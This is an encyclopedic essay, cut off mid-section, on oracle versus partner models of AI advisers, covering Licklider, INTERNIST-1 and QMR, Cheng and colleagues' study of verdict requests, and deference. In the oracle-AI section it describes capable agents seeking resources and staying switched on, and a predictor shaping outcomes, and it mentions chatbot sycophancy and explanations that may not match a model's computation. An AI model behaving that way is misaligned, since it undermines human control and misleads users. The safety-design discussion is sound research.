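# Oracle and Partner Models of the Human–AI Relationship, and How Partnership Differs from Deference

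## Two pictures of an AI adviser and where they came from

An adviser is a person or system that someone consults about what to believe or do while keeping the formal right to decide. AI systems now fill this role in medicine, law, finance and private life, and writers describe the relationship in two main ways. In the oracle model, the user asks a question and treats the answer as final. In the partner model, the user and the system work on a shared task and can correct each other. Both models are older than current AI. A version of the partner model was in print by 1960, and by 1990 the builders of a medical program were announcing that they had given up on the oracle model.

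A doctor might see a patient with a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and conclude that the patient has acute leukaemia. An AI adviser given the same four findings might instead diagnose subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slow infection of the heart's inner lining. The treatments have little in common, nobody yet knows which diagnosis is right, and the doctor must decide what to do next.

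Suppose the doctor treats the adviser as an oracle. The doctor replaces leukaemia with endocarditis in the notes and orders antibiotics. The output may include reasons, and the doctor may read them, but they don't affect the decision. If the system had named a third disease with equal confidence, the doctor would have adopted that instead. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting someone's judgment because it is theirs, not because of the reasons they give. It isn't obviously foolish, because patients benefit if the system is right much more often than the doctor in cases like this one. But the decision leaves out anything the doctor noticed and did not type in.

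Suppose instead that the doctor treats the adviser as a partner and works through the disagreement with it. The doctor asks what favours endocarditis, and the system's answer cites the combination of murmur and fever. The doctor objects that anaemia alone can produce a murmur, and adds that the patient bruises easily, which nobody had entered into the system. With the bruising included, leukaemia moves up the system's ranking. The output also lists a blood culture, which could show the bacteria, as not yet done. The doctor orders the culture and a blood film, and the final diagnosis may be endocarditis, leukaemia or something else. All this takes time, and it gives a doctor who is wrong more chances to lead a correct system to the wrong answer. The two doctors might also record the same diagnosis, and the notes alone would then not show which kind of relationship had produced it.

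### Design, label and conduct

Arguments about AI advisers often run together the design of a system, the label on it and the conduct of the people who use it. Design covers what the system takes in and gives back, who steers the exchange, and whether an objection from the user can change the output. The label is whatever makers, sellers and users call the thing: consultant, tool, assistant, colleague. Conduct is what people do with the output, above all when it contradicts them. (The phrase "oracle AI" adds to the muddle, since in AI safety it names a design, a system confined to answering questions, whatever its users then do with the answers.)

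The oracle and partner models describe a relationship, so which one applies in a given case depends on how the person and the AI behave. Design matters a good deal because it makes some behavior easy and some impossible. For example, a doctor cannot argue with a program that accepts only test results. But even when a program allows discussion, a doctor can still copy its first answer without questioning it.

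Recent interviews with doctors show that people can use the same type of software in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice trainees in Germany, found that participants typically worked out their own diagnostic ideas first and then used a large language model to check or challenge them. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A Dutch doctor in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described using one more like an oracle. Faced with a very ill woman of 60 and no idea what was wrong, the doctor asked a language model for its diagnosis and got back a rare systemic disease. The doctor then looked the disease up in a guidebook and found that the answer was right. Asking for a verdict fit the oracle model, but checking it did not. Both accounts are self-reports, and few doctors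 would tell a researcher that they copy, but they still make it hard to believe that the type of software determines the type of relationship.

### Licklider's colleague

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the partner picture an early and influential form in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He objected that the computers of the day could only work through problems that someone had fully specified beforehand, and he imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for the machine to take 5 minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds calculating. The result would be a 20-foot sheet of paper that only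 suggested a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle would be over. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

His evidence that this would help was slight, as he admitted. In 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, each of which defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently. He spent several hours converting the data and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

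Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from that record. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, draw the graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. He also hoped that computers would help people solve problems by trial and error, "turning up flaws in the reasoning" as they went, and make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action where the statistics allowed. But he gave them a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

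Licklider's machine is therefore a rather junior colleague. In the doctor's case, it would calculate how well leukaemia fits the findings and might expose a weak step, but it would not offer a rival diagnosis of equal standing. The doctor would judge its contribution, while it would have no comparable say over the doctor's. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads Licklider's essay as a vision of "co-equal" partnership and traces today's talk of AI "teammates" back to it. That lineage is plausible, but "co-equal" goes further than Licklider did.

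Licklider also expected symbiosis to be temporary. He conceded that machines would in the distant future outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he defended symbiosis as the way to do the best intellectual work in the meantime. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would be able to solve military problems by about 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. His case for partnership therefore depends on each side doing well what the other does badly. Where a machine comes to do all of the work better, partnership needs a different justification.

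### INTERNIST-1 and the long consultation

Licklider was describing machines that did not exist. INTERNIST-1, one of the most ambitious medical programs of the following decade, took almost the opposite form and gave diagnosis to the machine. It covered the whole of general internal medicine. To build it, the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to capture how Jack Myers, his colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, diagnosed disease. Myers had headed the medical school's department of medicine, and the best clinicians brought him their hardest cases. Pople had him think aloud about difficult patients and analysed his reasoning. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student.

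*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program worked. By then INTERNIST-1 held profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years of work. Each finding in a disease profile had two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of that disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also had a third number, its import, which did not depend on the disease and rated how much the finding needed explaining in any patient.

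The program used these to calculate a score for every disease that could explain any of the findings in the case. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for each finding it explained. It lost up to 30 for each finding it should have produced but the patient lacked, and up to 40 for each of the patient's findings it left unexplained. Diseases linked to a diagnosis already reached got a bonus. The program then identified the competitors of the leading disease, counting two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It used further questions to distinguish between the competitors.

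A full transcript reprinted in Miller (2010), *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, shows what this was like for the user. The patient, from a published 1969 case, is a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen. Using the program's vocabulary, the user types in 50 findings that she has and 15 that she lacks, then the command GO. The program narrows the field to two liver diseases and displays questions about blood fats, fatty deposits in the skin, misshapen red cells and kidney function. The user can enter further findings under each heading or answer yes, no or not available. After a handful of questions, the screen shows CONCLUDE: HEPATITIS CHRONIC ACTIVE, and the program moves on to the remaining unexplained findings. A session typically took 60 to 90 minutes.

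The user never enters a diagnosis in the transcript. The doctor with the leukaemia patient would have entered the fever, the murmur, the spleen and the blood count, but not the belief that they added up to leukaemia. The program also gave the user little to reason with once it had finished. When Miller and colleagues ran it on 19 difficult published cases, it did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. They concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and thought it still needed, among other things, a way to explain its "thinking". Without that, a doctor who disagreed with the program's diagnosis had little basis for doing anything other than accepting or ignoring it.

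The title of the 1982 paper calls the program a "consultant". A human consultant would listen to the doctor's opinion and answer objections to their own, but the program's design allowed much less exchange than that.

### From oracle to toolkit

Miller came to think that the project had the wrong goal. In the 2010 history, Miller writes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is hard, so a program that takes over the whole case solves a problem they seldom have. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Fred Masarie, a doctor who had left surgical training for the project, argued that early developers had adopted an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this helped to explain why so few doctors had taken up diagnostic expert systems.

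In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), Edward Shortliffe, whose own program MYCIN dealt with infections, described the Greek oracle model that critics were rejecting. In this model, a physician turns to a program for advice, answers its questions about the patient, and otherwise defers to its style of dialogue and its recommendations. Shortliffe agreed with the critics that the model wasted the physician's special skill in observation and gave the physician too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

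Development of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the replacement for INTERNIST-1, began in the mid-1980s. QMR ran on a personal computer, whereas INTERNIST-1 ran on a shared facility at Stanford, and using it directly required an account with federal grant support. QMR also split the long consultation into separate functions that the doctor could use in any order, each taking from seconds to a few minutes.

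These functions came at three levels. At the lowest, QMR was an electronic textbook. A doctor could ask which findings are most common in a given disease, or which diseases resemble gout, and the program would sort and display the relevant part of its knowledge base. The middle level combined pieces of that knowledge, so the doctor could enter a few worrying findings and ask what would account for them together. One of Miller's examples uses the four findings of the doctor's case: fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count. QMR quickly returned a ranked list of 135 possibilities, which had subacute bacterial endocarditis at the top and also included acute lymphocytic leukaemia. At the third level, the doctor could still run a consultation of the INTERNIST-1 kind.

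At the middle level, doctors could also enter their own diagnosis, which INTERNIST-1 had not allowed, and have QMR criticise it. This was the function that departed furthest from the oracle model. If a doctor entered leukaemia and the findings of the case, QMR would produce three ranked lists of findings: those that leukaemia explains, those that leukaemia should have produced but the patient does not have, and those that nobody had yet mentioned and that would be good to check next to help confirm the diagnosis.

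This comes partway to partnership, because the program could give a doctor grounds for doubting a diagnosis, and the doctor chose what to ask and when to stop. But the third list directed doctors towards confirming what they already believed. Miller's description also does not mention a list of findings that the diagnosis leaves unexplained. INTERNIST-1 had kept such a list for every disease it considered, and the leukaemia patient's list would include a murmur that did not fit the diagnosis. Correcting the program was slower still. A doctor could add findings and run the function again, but only the team in Pittsburgh could change the program's information about a disease, and they consulted the medical literature first.

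Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, calls the new approach a "catalyst" or toolkit model and casts the doctor as the system's "pilot". The designers did not claim to have built a partner. So the best-known early rejection of the oracle model led to something closer to an instrument under the user's control than to a partner the user might argue with.

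### The evidence for a changed relationship

The claim that doctors and diagnostic programs now had a new relationship rested on the designers' account of how their thinking had changed and on the design itself. Miller and Masarie present their argument as a belief and as a history of their own attitudes over a decade. Since they wrote the programs, their account is very good evidence about the design, and QMR clearly let doctors do things that INTERNIST-1 did not. The account is much weaker evidence about how doctors behaved when they used the programs.

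INTERNIST-1 was an experimental program that its developers judged unfit for clinical use, and very few people could run it. Few if any practising doctors can have deferred to its verdicts and later stopped. "Greek Oracle" described the role that the program's design gave its user, and people could only guess whether doctors would have played it.

The explanation for the poor uptake is also open to question. If the oracle model had kept doctors away, a program without it, such as QMR, should have done better. Yet QMR went on sale in the early 1990s and its sales eventually faltered. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, conceded that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though he insisted that this gave a misleading idea of the state of the art. In the 2010 history, Miller offers poor training as a hypothesis for QMR's faltering sales. This has some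 support from what the team saw when it gave free copies to physicians at the annual meetings of the American College of Physicians. The physicians expected functions that the program lacked and had not imagined the ones it had. Highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. A program that leaves the user in control therefore requires more of the user than one that gives a verdict, and a doctor who has not learned to use the critique function is likely to read only the top line of the ranked list.

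Nobody had established how doctors behaved when the program disagreed with them. For the leukaemia patient, one would want to know how often doctors switch to endocarditis after seeing the list, how often they switch when the list is wrong, and whether they switch because of the murmur or because endocarditis came first. The project did study its effect on users to some extent. *The Demise of the “Greek Oracle” Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* cites a 1989 prospective evaluation of a computer-assisted consultation service, and a companion study from the same year examined the diagnostic strategy of hospital trainees. But the standard Miller later urged on the field was based on results. According to Berner (2003), in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller proposed in 1996 that what finally matters is whether the user does better at a specified task with the system than without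 it.

Miller's test does not distinguish an oracle from a partner, though it is sensible for a medical device and improved on testing the program by itself. If a doctor working alone gets 70 cases in 100 right and a program gets 80, the doctor can also get 80 by copying the program every time. Together they then pass the test by ten cases, without the doctor weighing any reasons.

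## The oracle model: asking for a verdict

Someone who treats an adviser as an oracle asks a question and receives a verdict, which is one definite answer rather than material for working one out. They either do not see the reasons for the verdict or do not use them, and they stop inquiring once they have the answer. The doctor who changes a diagnosis from leukaemia to endocarditis because the program ranked endocarditis first is treating the program as an oracle.

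A calculator, a search engine, a chatbot and the ancient Greek oracle at Delphi each invite some of this conduct and not the rest.

### The features, tried on four advisers

A calculator leaves all of the framing to its user. If the user multiplies when they should have divided, the display doesn't show the mistake. Search engine users start with a loose question and revise it after seeing the first results. A chatbot could help with the framing by asking for what the user left out. But in *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that language models rarely ask clarifying questions, and tend to fill the gaps themselves and commit to an answer. Visitors to Delphi had often travelled a long way to ask their question, and Cheng and colleagues think that working it out was part of what made consulting an oracle worthwhile.

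Unlike a calculator, a traditional search engine leaves the user to reach a verdict. A doctor who searches for fever, murmur and anaemia gets links to journals, hospital websites and patient forums, and has to choose which to open, judge who wrote them and put the pieces together. A chatbot does that work before the doctor sees anything. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, warn that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which leaves users fewer occasions to check how far they should trust a claim. They also see a risk to how people remember and evaluate where information came from, which psychologists call source monitoring.

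A chatbot does have an advantage over a search engine, because the user can object to its answer. If told that the patient bruises easily, a chatbot can revise what it said, which a page of links cannot do. But it still leaves less of the judging to the user. Search engines that show a generated summary above the links fall somewhere in between.

The reasons behind an answer can be hidden in different ways. A calculator doesn't show its working, but anyone can redo the sum on paper. A search engine doesn't show how it ranks pages, though the reasons for a particular claim are usually on the linked page. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the computer scientist Ambuj Tewari compare chatbots with oracles in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026). According to a Romanian summary of their article,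 Financiarul's *De ce poate fi privit ChatGPT ca o autoritate*, they note that each operation inside a language model is simple arithmetic, but there are far too many for anyone to follow. They argue that this opacity is one reason people credit chatbots with authority.

Their example is Ask Delphi, a website that answered moral questions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in 2021, and it received 3 million questions within weeks. The researchers said they had not designed it as a moral authority and feared users would treat it as one. Opacity can only be part of the explanation, though. Most people could not explain how a calculator works either, yet they trust it because it is nearly always right.

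The oracle at Delphi gave the model its name but fits the last feature, closing the inquiry, rather badly. In Herodotus's account, the Athenians asked how to face the Persian invasion of 480 BC, and the priestess promised that a "wooden wall" would save them. Some citizens took this to mean a palisade on the Acropolis and others took it to mean the fleet, and they had to argue it out before they chose the ships. The answer had started an inquiry. (The classicist Joseph Fontenrose, who catalogued the replies in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), thought that most of the riddles were legend and most of the well-attested answers plain. The historical oracle may therefore have been closer to the model than the famous one.)

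Cheng and colleagues argue that traditional oracles are most useful as catalysts. An ambiguous reply makes people notice what they were hoping to hear, much as their feelings about a coin toss can tell them which option they already preferred. A specific, confident answer from a chatbot is less likely to have this effect. The result of a coin toss also doesn't depend on what the person wants, whereas chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with users because of their wishes or pressure rather than their reasons. Someone leaning towards resigning may hear that preference repeated and mistake it for a second opinion.

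An oracle relationship is not a fault in itself, since nobody minds when a calculator's answer closes an inquiry. Whether deferring is justified is a separate question. Closing the inquiry depends on the user much more than the other features do. Henderson's *There is no oracle* describes people on the social network X asking the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true in order to fact-check their opponents. They could ask Grok the same question and then read the sources.

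### Oracle AI as a safety design

The phrase "oracle AI" comes from a different debate, about which kinds of very capable system would be safe to build. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four kinds. Oracles answer questions, genies carry out a command and wait for the next one, sovereigns pursue broad aims in the world on their own, and tools are not built to pursue goals at all. He classified systems by what they do rather than by how people treat their answers.

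The case for building an oracle starts from a worry about agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so a capable agent might seek both, even if its designers didn't intend it to. A system that only answers questions cannot act on such aims directly, because a person decides whether to act on its answers.

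The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the best-known current advocate of this kind of design, which he calls Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI from a system that explains the world without trying to change it. They would use it to speed up research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help build more capable systems safely. Earlier work on AI oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence once it existed. Bengio's group instead wants to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world.

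LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the core of the design, the Predictor, which takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the output might be 0.05. Before training, another process sorts the data into two kinds. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as something a particular person said on a particular occasion, and its truth remains an open question for the Predictor. If a blogger wrote that a diet cures cancer, the data would record only that the blogger wrote it. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write without learning to imitate them.

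The training must also satisfy a condition that LawZero calls consequence-invariance, which means that the training signal cannot depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor gives an answer. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to make the forecast come true. A Predictor has no comparable incentive if its training does not reward it for the effects of its forecasts.

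Another layer decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. The system then estimates how likely releasing this figure is to lead to harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that second estimate is 30 per cent, the system withholds the figure.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the design. Its main product so far is a mathematical safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a Predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among the Predictors that training could produce, and training does not favour them. Under assumptions about how training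 proceeds, they prove that it is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Much of the argument depends on sorting the data, and they have not yet worked out an algorithm for doing so.

The system is still being built. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero needed to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and it may later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

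A finished Scientist AI might leave its users more to judge than an ordinary chatbot does. It would give probabilities, and someone who learns there is a 5 per cent chance of rain must still decide whether to move a wedding indoors. Under the 2025 proposal, users could also ask why each step of an explanation holds. As a guardrail, however, it would work much more like an oracle in the everyday sense, because software would compare its estimate with a threshold and block or allow the action without anyone weighing the reasons.

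### When an answer is enough

The main objection to oracle AI is that a system which never acts can still determine what happens if people do whatever it says. The person acting on its answers is then not much of a safeguard.

Bengio and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2025, noting that a published election forecast could change the result even if the forecaster did not care who won. They suggested asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence, and withholding forecasts that would have unacceptable effects. These measures might work for elections, but they help less with ordinary advice, which people ask for so that it can affect what they do. Consequence-invariance does not help much either, because it stops the system from learning to choose answers for their effects but does not stop the answers from having effects.

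Some evidence suggests that AI answers can influence people without giving them much to reason with. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The assistant, which could only give advice, generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. If many households consult the same few systems, such advice might shift spending across an economy, although the experiment did not test that.

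People also follow answers that are wrong. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, in which 359 participants answered questions with a chatbot available. When they consulted it, they followed its correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its incorrect advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Test questions differ greatly from decisions about a career or a country, but the small gap between the two figures casts doubt on people's ability to check a chatbot's answers.

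Defenders of the design can reply that a predictor without aims is much less dangerous than an agent with bad ones, even if people obey both. This seems right, because honest mistakes would tend to be scattered rather than add up to a plan. But Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest mistakes and from deliberate misuse by people from their safety argument. The design addresses the risk that the system has its own goals, and it can only indirectly influence how much users think before they act on an answer.

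### Asking a chatbot what to think or do

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on how often people ask chatbots for verdicts. They examined how people in real conversations phrase personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or whether a friend has behaved badly. Most research on overreliance instead counts how often people accept wrong answers, which is impossible when no answer is demonstrably wrong.

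They sorted requests by what the user wants help with and whether the user asks the model to judge for them. Two of the four kinds of task concern the user's beliefs, and the other two concern the user's actions. In each kind, the model can act as an oracle and supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or text, or it can take another role that leaves this to the user.

| Task | Oracle role and sample request | Alternative role and sample request |
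|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: say whether her message means she is upset | Contextualizer: give several ways to read her message |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: say whether my manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: list what bears on whether it was fair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: set my fitness goals | Strategist: suggest ways to arrive at fitness goals |
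| Writing | Ghost-writer: write a message to cancel for me | Editor: shorten the email I have drafted |

The team built this typology from earlier research on relationship advice and by reading batches of 100 real requests until no new roles turned up. They did not count a message as oracle use unless it contained an explicit request, so they excluded messages in which someone only tells a chatbot that they feel sad, even though that person may want guidance. They classified a request for "a good place to start" as Strategist.

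Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, then used definitions and examples to assign each message to one of the eight roles or to a category for everything else, such as coding, factual questions and fiction. To test it, two experts independently labelled 219 messages. Each agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of roughly 0.65 to 0.7. This is respectable for nine categories with unclear boundaries, but a careful reader would still have labelled a good many messages differently.

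Even a perfect label would describe only the request. One person might ask a chatbot to decide whether they should resign, dislike the answer, and so realise that they want to stay. Another might ask for five options and take the first. Under this method, the first request would count as oracle use and the second as an alternative to it, even though only the second person deferred. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that prompts do not reveal what people do with the answers. Their data can therefore show how people frame questions, including whether they ask for a verdict, but not whether the answer ended the inquiry.

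### Is oracle use rising?

Cheng and colleagues first examined about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Some 60,000 came from WildChat, which covers February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, collected from 1,058 people in 2026. Most prompts were not personal questions. In both collections, more than 90 per cent of the personal requests about beliefs took the oracle form, meaning that people asked outright for an interpretation or a moral judgment. About half of the personal requests for help with choosing or writing took that form. In ThoughtTrace, men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least weekly made more oracle requests than others.

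In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator roles made up a growing share of personal questions, while Strategist requests declined. Across all prompts, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant. ThoughtTrace covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend.

The evidence for later years comes from donated chat histories. The team recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had at least 50 past conversations. They donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of their personal questions rose fairly steadily from quarter to quarter (its correlation with time was 0.80). Decision-maker and Interpreter requests grew, and Strategist requests again declined.

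This trend is weaker than it looks. The earliest period contains 82 messages from three people, while the last contains 23,714 from all 52, so part of the rise might reflect who had joined by then rather than changes in anyone's habits. Oracle requests rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent of all messages, but this trend is not statistically significant. The models also changed over these years, and Cheng and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this from changes in the users.

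Not every kind of oracle use grew. Between September 2024 and August 2026, Ghost-writer requests fell in conversations about work and in those about relationships. Decision-maker requests rose for work but showed no clear change for relationships. These 52 people seem to have asked for more verdicts over time when they raised personal matters, but it is still uncertain whether the wider public has done the same.

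### What people think they are doing

Before they saw any analysis, the donors reported which roles they used AI for and how often. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked Decision-maker fourth, though it was actually first, and Deliberator second, though it was second from last. The errors were mostly flattering, as people remembered asking for help with thinking when they had asked what to do.

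The team then showed each donor a report on their own AI use, with examples from their messages. All but one accepted the report as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. Twenty-five said they used AI about the right amount, and 23 said they used it more than they would like. When they described one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less as an oracle. One donor said they asked for decisions mainly under stress and worked things out for themselves once life had calmed down.

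The wording may have encouraged some of this regret. The report called oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to find that they mostly ask for the first. But the wording cannot explain why the donors' memories were wrong, because the earlier survey described the roles more neutrally. The study also did not track whether the donors changed anything afterwards.

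### Why people ask for verdicts, and what might change it

Cheng and colleagues tested two possible causes, the first being how people think of AI. In an experiment, 520 participants discussed a decision they were facing, such as whether to ask for a raise, with a partner described as either an AI system or another person. The partner was always a language model, which played a human in the second case. Participants made oracle requests in 20.0 per cent of their messages to the apparent AI and in 11.1 per cent of their messages to the apparent human.

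Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that people's perceptions of AI matter. But in the first messages, before the partner had replied, the rates were 29.7 and 26.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap widened during the conversation, when the two partners were also writing in different styles, so the style of the replies may explain much of it. People who described AI in warmer terms beforehand did make more oracle requests, though this is only a correlation.

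The study's only evidence linking requests to decisions also comes from the experiment. Participants who made at least one oracle request shifted further on their decision than those who made none, but they may have been less decided to begin with. On average, participants shifted about as far after talking to the apparent human as after talking to the apparent AI.

The other possible cause is how the model behaves. The team reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned an affirming, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. These differences are small, but the random assignment makes them better evidence of a cause than the trends are. Over the three weeks, users of the challenging chatbot also increasingly asked it to judge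 what was right. Both findings count against the idea of partnership in which an AI system that pushes back makes its users think for themselves.

The proposed remedies change the models' replies. Telling a model that the user wants to figure things out for themselves made it less likely to supply a verdict. When the team let models infer the user's goal, the commercial ones inferred about half the time that the user wanted a fast answer, while smaller open models rarely did. The team also retrained four open models on pairs of replies, one that decided for the user and a preferred one that did not. For someone wondering whether to do a PhD, the preferred reply might offer facts about PhD programmes or questions to think about, but no recommendation. The retraining reduced verdicts about as much as the instructions did.

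Automated quality ratings fell most for the models whose retraining removed the most verdicts. The team then asked 198 people to choose between replies from the original and retrained models. People asked which reply they preferred chose the retrained model's 46 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people asked to choose as if they wanted to reason the matter out for themselves. Both figures are close to half, but a company that tunes its models to what users like in the moment would have a slight reason to keep the verdicts.

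## Authority and deference: when an adviser's judgment replaces one's own

Deference, or adopting a judgment because it is the adviser's, is easy to confuse with several other things that people do with advice.

### Deference and its neighbours

The doctor with the feverish patient could write "endocarditis" without deferring to the program. A doctor who had settled on that diagnosis before opening the program, and then found it at the top of the list, merely agrees with the program, because the doctor would still hold the belief without consulting it.

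A person who is persuaded changes their mind because of the reasons they are given. For example, a doctor who first suspects leukaemia reads in an AI's output that fever and a murmur together suggest a heart infection, and changes their mind because of the murmur. The same remark from a medical student would have had the same effect.

Reliance means using an output in one's work, whether or not one believes it. A doctor might check an adviser's list of possible diagnoses for diseases they forgot, while thinking the ranking is nonsense. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes the same distinction for human experts, whom we can rely on without believing them on their authority.

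Obedience concerns action, so a junior doctor may start antibiotics because a consultant ordered them and still think that the patient has leukaemia. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Jäger (2022) credits Benjamin McMyler with observing that people can obey an order without trusting that it is the right one, but cannot believe an authority without trusting it for the truth.

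Jäger also retells a story by the logician Joseph Bocheński that is close to the border between deference and obedience. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that he should pass point A at 9,500 feet and then fly on to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet through C and D instead, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. He deferred if he had come to think the instructor's route was better, but obeyed if he still preferred his own and flew the other because trainees do as they're told.

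Delegation means handing over a task. When a hospital lets software sort incoming scans by urgency, its staff may have no view about which scan should come first, so the software's judgment doesn't replace theirs.

### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Philosophers also state deference as a rule about degrees of confidence, or credences, which run from 0 to 1. Let A be some statement, such as "this patient has endocarditis". Someone treats a source as an expert about A if, for every value x,

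P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x.

When a person treats an adviser as an expert on A, their probability for A, given that the expert's is x, is also x. For example, someone who treats the weather service as an expert, and learns only that it puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, will put it at 70 per cent too.

Two people who believe the same thing can still disagree in their credences, or how confident they are. For example, a doctor may be 60 per cent sure that a patient has endocarditis, while an adviser's output puts the probability at 90 per cent. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, follows Jäger in calling this a weak disagreement, and asks whether a layperson should move all the way to the authority's credence.

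The word "only" in the weather example limits the formula to someone who has learned the expert's number and has nothing else to go on. Most people who consult an adviser know something else relevant, and the formula leaves open whether their probability should stay at x once they take that into account.

A source can deserve to be treated as an expert because it knows more facts or because it reasons better from them. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind a database expert and the second an analyst expert. The weather service is a database expert because it has satellite data that its users lack. A statistician who helps a biologist interpret measurements is an analyst expert, and may know nothing about the organism being studied.

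With an analyst, the number to adopt is the one the analyst would give after hearing one's own evidence. If B stands for that evidence, the rule becomes

P(A | B, and the expert's probability for A given B is x) = x.

Suppose an AI adviser gives endocarditis a probability of 0.6 without knowing about bruising that the doctor has seen on the patient, and would lower it to 0.3 if told. A doctor who regards the adviser as the better reasoner should adopt 0.3. The doctor then defers completely to the adviser on how to weigh the evidence, but supplies an observation that halves the probability.

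AI advisers often have one of the two kinds of superiority without the other. A chatbot's training data covers more medicine than any doctor could read, but the chatbot has only the information someone has supplied about a particular patient. The user has nearly all the evidence for many of the personal questions that Cheng and colleagues studied, such as whether a friend's message means she is upset. On such questions, a chatbot could at best be an analyst of the part of the story that the user chose to tell.

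### What makes a source an authority

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than oneself to get at the truth in some domain. Jäger points out that if one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second.

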